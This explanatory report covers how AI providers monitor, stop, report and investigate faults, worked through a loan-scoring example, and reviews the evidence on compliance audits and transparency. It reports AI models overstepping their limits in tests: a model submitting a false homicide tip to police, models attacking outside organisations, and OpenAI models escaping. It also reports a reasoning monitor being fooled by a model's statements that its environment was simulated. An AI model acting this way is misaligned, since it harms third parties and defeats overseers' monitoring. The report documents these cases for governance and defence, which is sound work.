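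Some politicians want to revive separate rules for AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new European law. Later that month, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that lawmakers were split and quoted a Green MEP who said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Product liability already covers exploding chargers. The refused applicant's case is a better argument for a new law, because three companies contributed to the decision and the applicant cannot see which of them made the mistake.

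## How does a provider prepare for failures and incidents?

A refused applicant who cannot tell which company made the mistake has little chance of compensation, so it is important that the companies notice and stop faults quickly. A provider can prepare by deciding what counts as an incident, how to detect one, who will act, what will replace the service and whom to tell. Providers of ordinary software do the same, but these steps are harder with AI, mainly because a faulty model keeps giving plausible answers.

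### What delay costs

The loan scorer handles 50,000 applications a year, or about 137 a day. Suppose the developer updates the model, and the share of applicants it wrongly refuses rises from 0.4 to 2 per cent.

| Time until someone stops it | Applications | Wrongly refused at 2% | Wrongly refused at the usual 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 137 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 days | 959 | 19 | 4 |
| 60 days | 8,219 | 164 | 33 |
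| 91 days | 12,466 | 249 | 50 |

These figures are for one bank, before its loan officers review the refusals. If the officers still catch 60 per cent of the errors, about 66 of the 164 people wrongly refused in 60 days will not get their loan. The last row is possible for this firm because its risk register requires only a quarterly sample. A fault that began the day after one sample could continue until the next.

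### Deciding what counts as an incident

A payroll program that calculates the wrong salary has a bug, but a loan scorer makes some mistakes even when it works as intended, and the firm and the bank have accepted a certain number of them. One wrongful refusal is therefore a complaint to put right, while a jump in the rate of wrongful refusals is an incident. For other failures, such as showing one applicant's payslip to another, a single case should count as an incident.

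A World Internet Conference report defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, property loss or infringement of rights. This definition leaves out near misses, such as a faulty update that an engineer withdraws before any bank uses it. A provider should record near misses too, because the same fault could reach customers next time. The report found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

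### Watching a service that keeps answering

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. The provider's plan for this monitoring is part of its technical documentation, but there is little agreement on how to do the monitoring well.

For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring and listed the problems in each.

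| Category | What it would mean for the loan scorer | Problems that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still refuse few sound applicants? | Too few cases with known right answers; no agreed baselines or thresholds |
| Operational | Does it answer on time at every bank? | Logs scattered across different systems |
| Human factors | Do officers still catch its errors? | Little research on how people and AI systems affect each other; users ignore feedback requests |
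| Security | Has anyone manipulated it? | Models may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it still meet the law and the terms of use? | Rules change and differ between places; few organisations track breaches of their terms |
| Large-scale impacts | Is it shutting a district out of credit? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any single case |

Some problems affected all six categories. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. Companies had little incentive to publish incidents, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Monitoring can also expose private data, since someone has to read the logs. Several participants asked who should do the monitoring, and one asked who could act on the results.

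Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. For the loan scorer, human factors include the officers' review. The study collected opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails or which methods work best.

A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the firm can instead monitor the share of applications the scorer refuses. If this is normally 20 per cent, the faulty update would raise it to 21.6 per cent. But in one week at one bank, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 1.3 percentage points, so the bank would probably not notice the rise. Over 60 days, the typical variation shrinks to 0.4 points and the rise becomes noticeable, but by then the scorer would have wrongly refused 164 people.

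The scoring firm could see the problem much sooner. Its ten banks together receive about 9,600 applications a week, more than one bank receives in 60 days, so the rise in refusals would show within a week if the update reached all of them. This is a strong reason for the provider to monitor the service even when the banks run it. But the rise could have another cause, since refusals also increase when a bank attracts riskier applicants.

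### Setting alarm levels

Ordinary software tests usually pass or fail, but an AI system's test results can vary by chance. The provider therefore needs to set an alarm level, below which it treats a drop in results as a real decline.

The firm could keep 1,000 past applications that experienced officers have judged, and run them through the scorer after every update. It would expect 4 errors at the usual error rate of 0.4 per cent, and 20 at 2 per cent. If it sets the alarm at 10 errors, a scorer that is working normally will trigger it in fewer than 1 in 100 tests, and a scorer with a 2 per cent error rate will fail to trigger it in about 1 in 200. This test could catch the faulty update on the first day, or before it affects any applicant if the developer gives notice, but it can't detect a change in who applies.

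A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged flawed tasks in the training of the company's own models. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use for longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. The scoring firm could require a second person to approve each dismissal, and could record the reason for it.

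### Naming who may switch it off

Stopping the scorer is expensive, and the evidence that it is faulty will often be uncertain. An engineer who has to persuade the sales director first may lose several days. The firm should therefore name someone who can stop it without approval, with a deputy for nights and holidays, and promise not to punish them for a false alarm.

They also need an option less drastic than a complete shutdown. If the fault only causes wrongful refusals, the bank can keep the scorer's approvals and have officers assess from scratch every application the scorer would refuse, which is about 30 a day instead of 137. The firm must first check that the approvals are still sound, because an update that damaged refusals may also have damaged approvals.

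The firm and the bank might agree on a plan like this:

| Event | Act when | First action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More wrongful refusals | 10 errors in 1,000 test cases | Officers assess all refusals afresh | Firm's product manager |
| Leak of personal data | One confirmed case | Turn off document lookup | Firm's head of security |
| Outage | 30 minutes without scores | Switch to the fallback | Bank's head of lending |
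| Action nobody authorised, if the service includes an agent | One case | Withdraw the agent's permissions | Either company |

### Keeping a fallback and rehearsing it

Software teams often respond to a bad update by restoring the previous version. The scoring firm can do this only if the developer still offers the old model, which depends on their contract. Otherwise the bank needs another way to assess loans.

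The simple scorecard described earlier wrongly refused 650 of 50,000 applicants, or 1.3 per cent. That is worse than the scorer when the scorer's error rate is 0.4 per cent, but better when it is 2 per cent. The companies should therefore use the scorecard whenever they believe the scorer's error rate has passed 1.3 per cent. They may want to switch earlier, because officers can see the scorecard's reasons and correct more of its mistakes.

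Assessing every application by hand is slower. If 200 applications arrive each working day and each takes half an hour, the bank needs about 13 officers who do nothing else.

A rehearsal shows whether the plan works. Many firms practise for an outage by turning a system off, but that does not prepare anyone for a scorer that keeps running but gives wrong scores. The firm could run copies of past applications through a deliberately damaged scorer and time how long its staff take to notice, without putting any real applicant at risk. The bank could also run the scorecard alongside the scorer for a day to check that the scorecard's data still loads and that staff remember how to use it.

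### The resilience rules that banks already follow

Financial regulators have required much of this preparation for years, whatever technology a bank uses. UK banks must identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they could accept. They must also map what each service depends on and show that they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

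The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, oversee suppliers and report major incidents. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service falls under DORA like any other technology. A bank must send its first notice within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an update within 72 hours of that notice and a final report within a month of the last update. If the scorer causes such an incident, the bank will need answers from the scoring firm the same day.

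Both systems also apply to some suppliers directly. DORA provides for oversight of technology suppliers that are critical to the financial sector. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators published the rules for these companies in November 2024. A large model developer could qualify one day, but a scoring firm with ten customers almost certainly would not.

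Shelby argues that these rules fit AI badly because they assume a service is either working or not. If the bank's tolerance is "no more than two days without loan decisions", the faulty update never breaches it, because the scorer still produces decisions every day, even though it wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants. A bank may also divide the work between teams that rarely share records, with one checking models for fairness and another planning for outages. Shelby proposes setting limits on wrong answers and ranking each AI system by how critical it is and how easily the bank could replace it.

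The proposal is sensible, but it may need less new law than the argument suggests. According to Shelby, a UK tolerance can cover the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so the bank could already set a limit of, say, 20 wrongful refusals from any one fault. DORA's criteria for a major incident also include the number of customers affected and damage to data integrity. The harder problem is counting wrongful refusals, which a bank must do to enforce a limit on them. Shelby illustrates the method with three example systems but has not yet shown that the method works in a real bank.

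### Telling authorities and the people affected

Several laws set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Only the AI Act's reporting duty will apply to the scoring firm, starting in December 2027. The other rules in the table apply to model developers.

| Rule | What to report | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Provider of a high-risk system tells the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
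| EU Code of Practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches, involving a model with systemic risk | Developer that signed the Code tells the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death | Developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
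| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | Large developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The firm may have to report the faulty loan update if the errors mostly affect one ethnic group, because such errors may well breach a duty that protects fundamental rights. Errors that affect applicants at random probably breach no such duty. The firm therefore has to compare how the errors affect different groups before it knows whether it must report. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

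All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, or establishes that one has happened. A provider that finds a fault after 60 days and reports it within 15 has met the deadline, and the deadline never starts for a provider that doesn't look for faults. Article 72 reduces this problem by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems, but it sets no time limit for finding a fault.

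Detecting and reporting an incident can take a long time, as a case in Philadelphia shows. During an automated test on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, so no detective had spent time on it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

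Anthropic's preparation had two gaps. Its instructions forbade the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data but did not rule out submitting forms, and nobody caught the submission in time to warn the police promptly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal. The company has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is not clear that any of the deadlines in the table would have applied, because the tip caused no injury or damage.

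Article 73 also does not require a provider to tell the people harmed. EU data protection law does require that people be told about some leaks of their data. After a leak, the bank must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, and must tell the applicants without undue delay if the risk to them is high. No similar rule covers the 164 people whom the scorer wrongly refused. They may assume that they deserved the refusal and give up on buying a house, so the companies should agree in advance that the bank will write to them and offer a new assessment.

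### Repairing the fault and finding its cause

To find those 164 people, the bank would have to reread about 1,800 refusals from the 60 days, compared with about 200 after seven days. The firm must also keep the faulty version and its logs. Under Article 73, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The bank can still stop using the scorer immediately.

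Finding out why a model did something is much harder than finding a fault in ordinary software, which an engineer can often trace to a line of code. Anthropic's investigation of its models' attacks on outside organisations shows this difficulty. Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' escape. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, the earliest from April.

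Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected. Nobody had properly checked the connections beforehand or monitored the tests closely enough. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic later acknowledged relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

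Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, identified the three incidents on the second, and began notifying the organisations three days later. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything themselves. However, months had passed before anyone looked for incidents, and it was another company's disclosure that prompted the review.

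In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A firm that discovers one fault should therefore check whether its search could have missed more, for example by bringing in an outside investigator.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. If Anthropic had kept its first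 explanation, it might have repaired the test environment without addressing the models' behaviour.

By the end of August, Anthropic had introduced software that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to include what is off limits in the instructions, and to monitor in real time. These changes apply to tests of powerful models without their usual safeguards, but a scoring firm could use the same approach for an agent that requests documents or pays out loans.

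Automated monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the first three incidents, the new blocking software reliably caught them. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated. If the scoring firm uses a second model to check the scorer, that model should assess the application without seeing the scorer's explanation.

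## Do the frameworks change what providers do?

Rules for AI providers have probably led some firms to produce documents they would not otherwise have written. Many other firms have published nothing, and some of the documents are poor. A provider can also write a good incident plan and never rehearse it, or adopt a fairness policy and never test its product. Researchers have counted firms' published documents and checked their contents, scored companies' disclosures and interviewed staff, but none of the studies discussed here shows that a law, standard or certificate has reduced the harm AI services do.

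### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City is a good place to study compliance because outsiders can count the audit summaries that its law requires employers to publish. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

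The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, with the same kind of ratio as in the loan example. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though it may still face a discrimination claim. The duties fall on the employer, as the deployer, even though most employers rent their tools from a provider. The city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

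In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers' websites as job seekers would, about five months after the law took effect. Only 18 employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit, and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice for candidates.

The 95 per cent of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong.

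An employer also has reasons not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and an employer that skips it has a 1 in 100 chance of paying a full year's fine. The expected fine is about $5,500, so skipping the audit is cheaper. Publishing a bad result could also help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which may cost much more.

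### What the audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, though not all of that software makes the kind of recommendation the law covers.

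Fifty-three per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, the US rule of thumb for possible discrimination. In the earlier study's audits, 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. The first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios, so the comparison doesn't show that the earlier audits had better results. For example, if an audit reports 20 ratios, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is 56 per cent.

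The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of the most successful group and 40 of the 100 applicants who say they belong to a minority, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their ethnicity. If they all belonged to the minority, the true ratio would be 0.53 if the tool selected none of them and 1.2 if it selected them all.

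Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that this case is unlikely, since it requires all the missing applicants to come from one group. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

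Some audits contained almost no evidence about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such a test can show only whether the generator treats groups equally. Another auditor declared that tools "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

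Employers did not always repeat the exercise either. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, which would end the duty.

### One problem or seventeen

A law of this kind depends on someone checking the documents. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and the New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

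The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers obeyed the law.

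The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has more capacity to carry them out. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. If employers start publishing more audits, that would suggest weak enforcement, and not just the law's wording, had kept the numbers low.

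The city has had similar trouble keeping track of its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has only partly implemented recommendations from 2023 and still lacks a complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools. The city relies on the agencies to report what they use. A spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

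### A tool that passes overall but fails for some jobs

An honest audit can still miss discrimination if it combines data from several employers, as New York's law allows. Suppose two banks use the same loan scorer. It approves 60 of 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups at the first bank. At the second, it approves 40 of 100 from one group and 25 of 100 from the other, a ratio of 0.63. Across both banks, it approves 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 85 of 200 from the other, so the combined ratio is 0.85 and the scorer appears to pass.

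Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real hiring data. They studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. One provider, pymetrics, had screened them all by comparing how applicants and the employer's existing staff played online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

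The researchers then examined each job separately. In 17.6 per cent of the 772 positions with enough data, Black applicants' ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 10.6 per cent. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to such positions.

This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had designed them to avoid such gaps. A provider can therefore have a sensible control, and even an outside review of it, and still not get the intended result for every customer.

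The data are also relevant to the risk of many organisations sharing one provider. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected by chance. An audit of a single employer's tool cannot detect this pattern.

These records end about six months before New York's law took effect, so they cannot show whether the law changed anything. They also include the ethnicity of only 40 per cent of applicants. But they come closer than the published audits to showing what happened to the people the tools assessed.

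### Disclosure by model developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop large general-purpose models on how much they publish about their data, computing power, testing, use policies and other matters. It has appeared three times.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
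| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on information that was already public, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is some of the clearest evidence that an outside request with no legal force can change what companies disclose.

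The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed many of the indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies. The new companies do not explain the whole drop, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral). However, a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points because the indicators changed.

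Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. This matters to anyone who rents a model, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being able to do the task.

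Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they published more about topics such as how customers may use their models. The code may have encouraged this, but companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored even higher and took the top three places. Wan and colleagues do not establish why, but one possible reason is that business customers ask for documents before they buy, as the bank might ask the scoring firm.

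The index appeared before California's disclosure law took effect and before the EU's AI Office could enforce its rules for model developers, so it provides no evidence of how well those rules work. It also measures openness rather than safety, so a developer could gain points for describing a test that its model had failed and lose points for keeping a good test secret.

The reports that developers write under the G7's Hiroshima code have a similar limit. They can show what a company says it does, but an outsider needs other evidence to check whether its staff do it. Scoring a company's safety framework does not solve this either, because a company could score highly for having clear thresholds and safeguards on paper while its staff still have too little time to test a model before release.

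### What gets in the way inside firms

Interviews can show why staff do not carry out the plans. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) held one-hour interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers already used AI in their main business. The participants worked in fields such as data analysis, security, customer support and marketing. Only one worked for a firm with 10 to 50 employees, so the table shows that person's answers separately.

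| Problem | Participants who raised it, out of 15 | Raised by the person from the small firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms rush to introduce AI without dealing with its risks properly | 13 | Yes |
| No standards specific to trustworthy AI | 11 | Yes |
| Responsibility is unclear | 10 | Yes |
| Departments work separately and communicate badly | 10 | Yes |
| Firms have to trust other companies' compliance blindly | 10 | No |
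| Too few tools for assessing AI | 8 | Yes |
| No systematic testing for bias | 6 | Yes |
| Too little time or money to test for bias and reduce it | 6 | Yes |
| Confusion about what the AI Act will change | 5 | Yes |

Confusion about the law was the least common of these problems. Clearer guidance would help, but it would not by itself give firms time to test their products or get their departments to talk to each other. Three participants described AI councils or steering committees, which might help with coordination, but the interviews do not show whether any law led their firms to create them.

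The sample is too small to estimate how common these problems are. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and none were machine learning engineers. Many answers also give participants' views of other companies' behaviour. For example, two participants said that auditors face financial pressure to approve a client's compliance, which is plausible but doesn't show that any auditor gave in to that pressure.

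The evidence on small firms is especially thin because it comes from one executive. However, the same compliance work takes up a larger share of a small firm's time. If it takes one engineer three months, it uses 2.5 per cent of a ten-person firm's working year, but only 0.025 per cent of a thousand-person firm's. The small firm may also have nobody to spare who understands both the model and the law.

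In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) developed a framework for running AI services from interviews, workshops and surveys with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes. They warn that introducing a full framework too early can cause inefficiency and frustration, and advise organisations to start with small projects and add processes as they gain experience. They also describe highly centralised organisations that invest heavily in frameworks but have few working AI services.

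This advice comes from experience, and the researchers did not compare firms that followed it with firms that did not. The law also limits how far firms can follow it. From December 2027, a firm that puts a new credit scorer on the EU market must meet all the high-risk duties from the start, however inexperienced it is. Such a firm could reasonably begin with a short risk register and a simple approval process, but it could not put off testing until it had more staff.

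### Whether fewer people come to harm

None of these studies compares the number of incidents at firms that follow a framework, or hold a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001, with the number at similar firms that do not. They therefore provide no evidence on whether frameworks or certificates increase or reduce incidents.

The World Internet Conference found that most countries it assessed lack stable incident reporting, which is one obstacle to measuring whether the frameworks reduce incidents. Even with good records, a study would need many services. If 10 per cent of uncertified AI services had a serious incident each year and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 certified and 430 uncertified services to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

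The results could also be misleading, because firms that monitor their services well notice more of their incidents. Suppose a certified firm has 10 incidents in a year and notices 8, while an uncertified firm has 15 and notices 3. The certified firm would record more incidents despite having fewer. Firms that seek certification may also have already been more careful, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is.

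Researchers could avoid some of these problems by measuring outcomes themselves. For instance, with records like those from pymetrics that continued past July 2023, they could compare jobs in New York with jobs elsewhere before and after the law took effect. If the gaps between ethnic groups shrank only in New York, the law would be a likely cause. Such a study needs a provider's cooperation or a legal right to the data, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers create new ways for independent researchers to get access.

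### Whether paperwork displaces safety work

Critics of detailed documentation argue that it takes staff time away from making the service safer, as when an engineer writes a policy for an inspector instead of testing the scorer. The New York audits support part of this argument, since someone had to commission, write and publish a report on randomly generated scores, and the report protected no applicant. Such a report may also do harm if an employer concludes from it that the tool needs no further checks.

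The objection is plausible, especially for small firms, but none of the studies measured how many hours firms moved from testing to paperwork. A firm with less paperwork might spend the extra time on new features instead of testing. Thirteen of the 15 people interviewed in Ireland and the UK described a rush to introduce AI without proper attention to risk, which suggests that paperwork is not the only obstacle to safety work.

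Supporters of written duties argue that documents give staff and regulators something to act on. An engineer who wants to delay a release can point to a test limit the firm has already signed rather than rely on personal opinion. The comptroller's auditors could find 17 potential problems because the law required companies to publish their audits, and Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate ratios because some audits stated how many applicants were missing. Seven of the 15 interviewees also thought that fines and orders to stop an activity at least somewhat helped to control companies.

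This is the stronger argument when a firm cannot produce the document without doing the safety work. The scoring firm cannot honestly record "4 errors in 1,000 applications" unless it has run the test, and the bank can ask to see the results. The firm can write that it "takes fairness seriously" without testing anything. Even a good record is of little use if nobody reads it carefully, as the city's review of the 32 audits showed.

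Badly designed written duties can also discourage testing. Wright and colleagues point out that a firm may avoid learning about a problem if knowing about it could expose the firm to legal claims. Colorado's disclosure duty allows this because it covers only known limitations, whereas a duty to test, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, would require the firm to look for problems.
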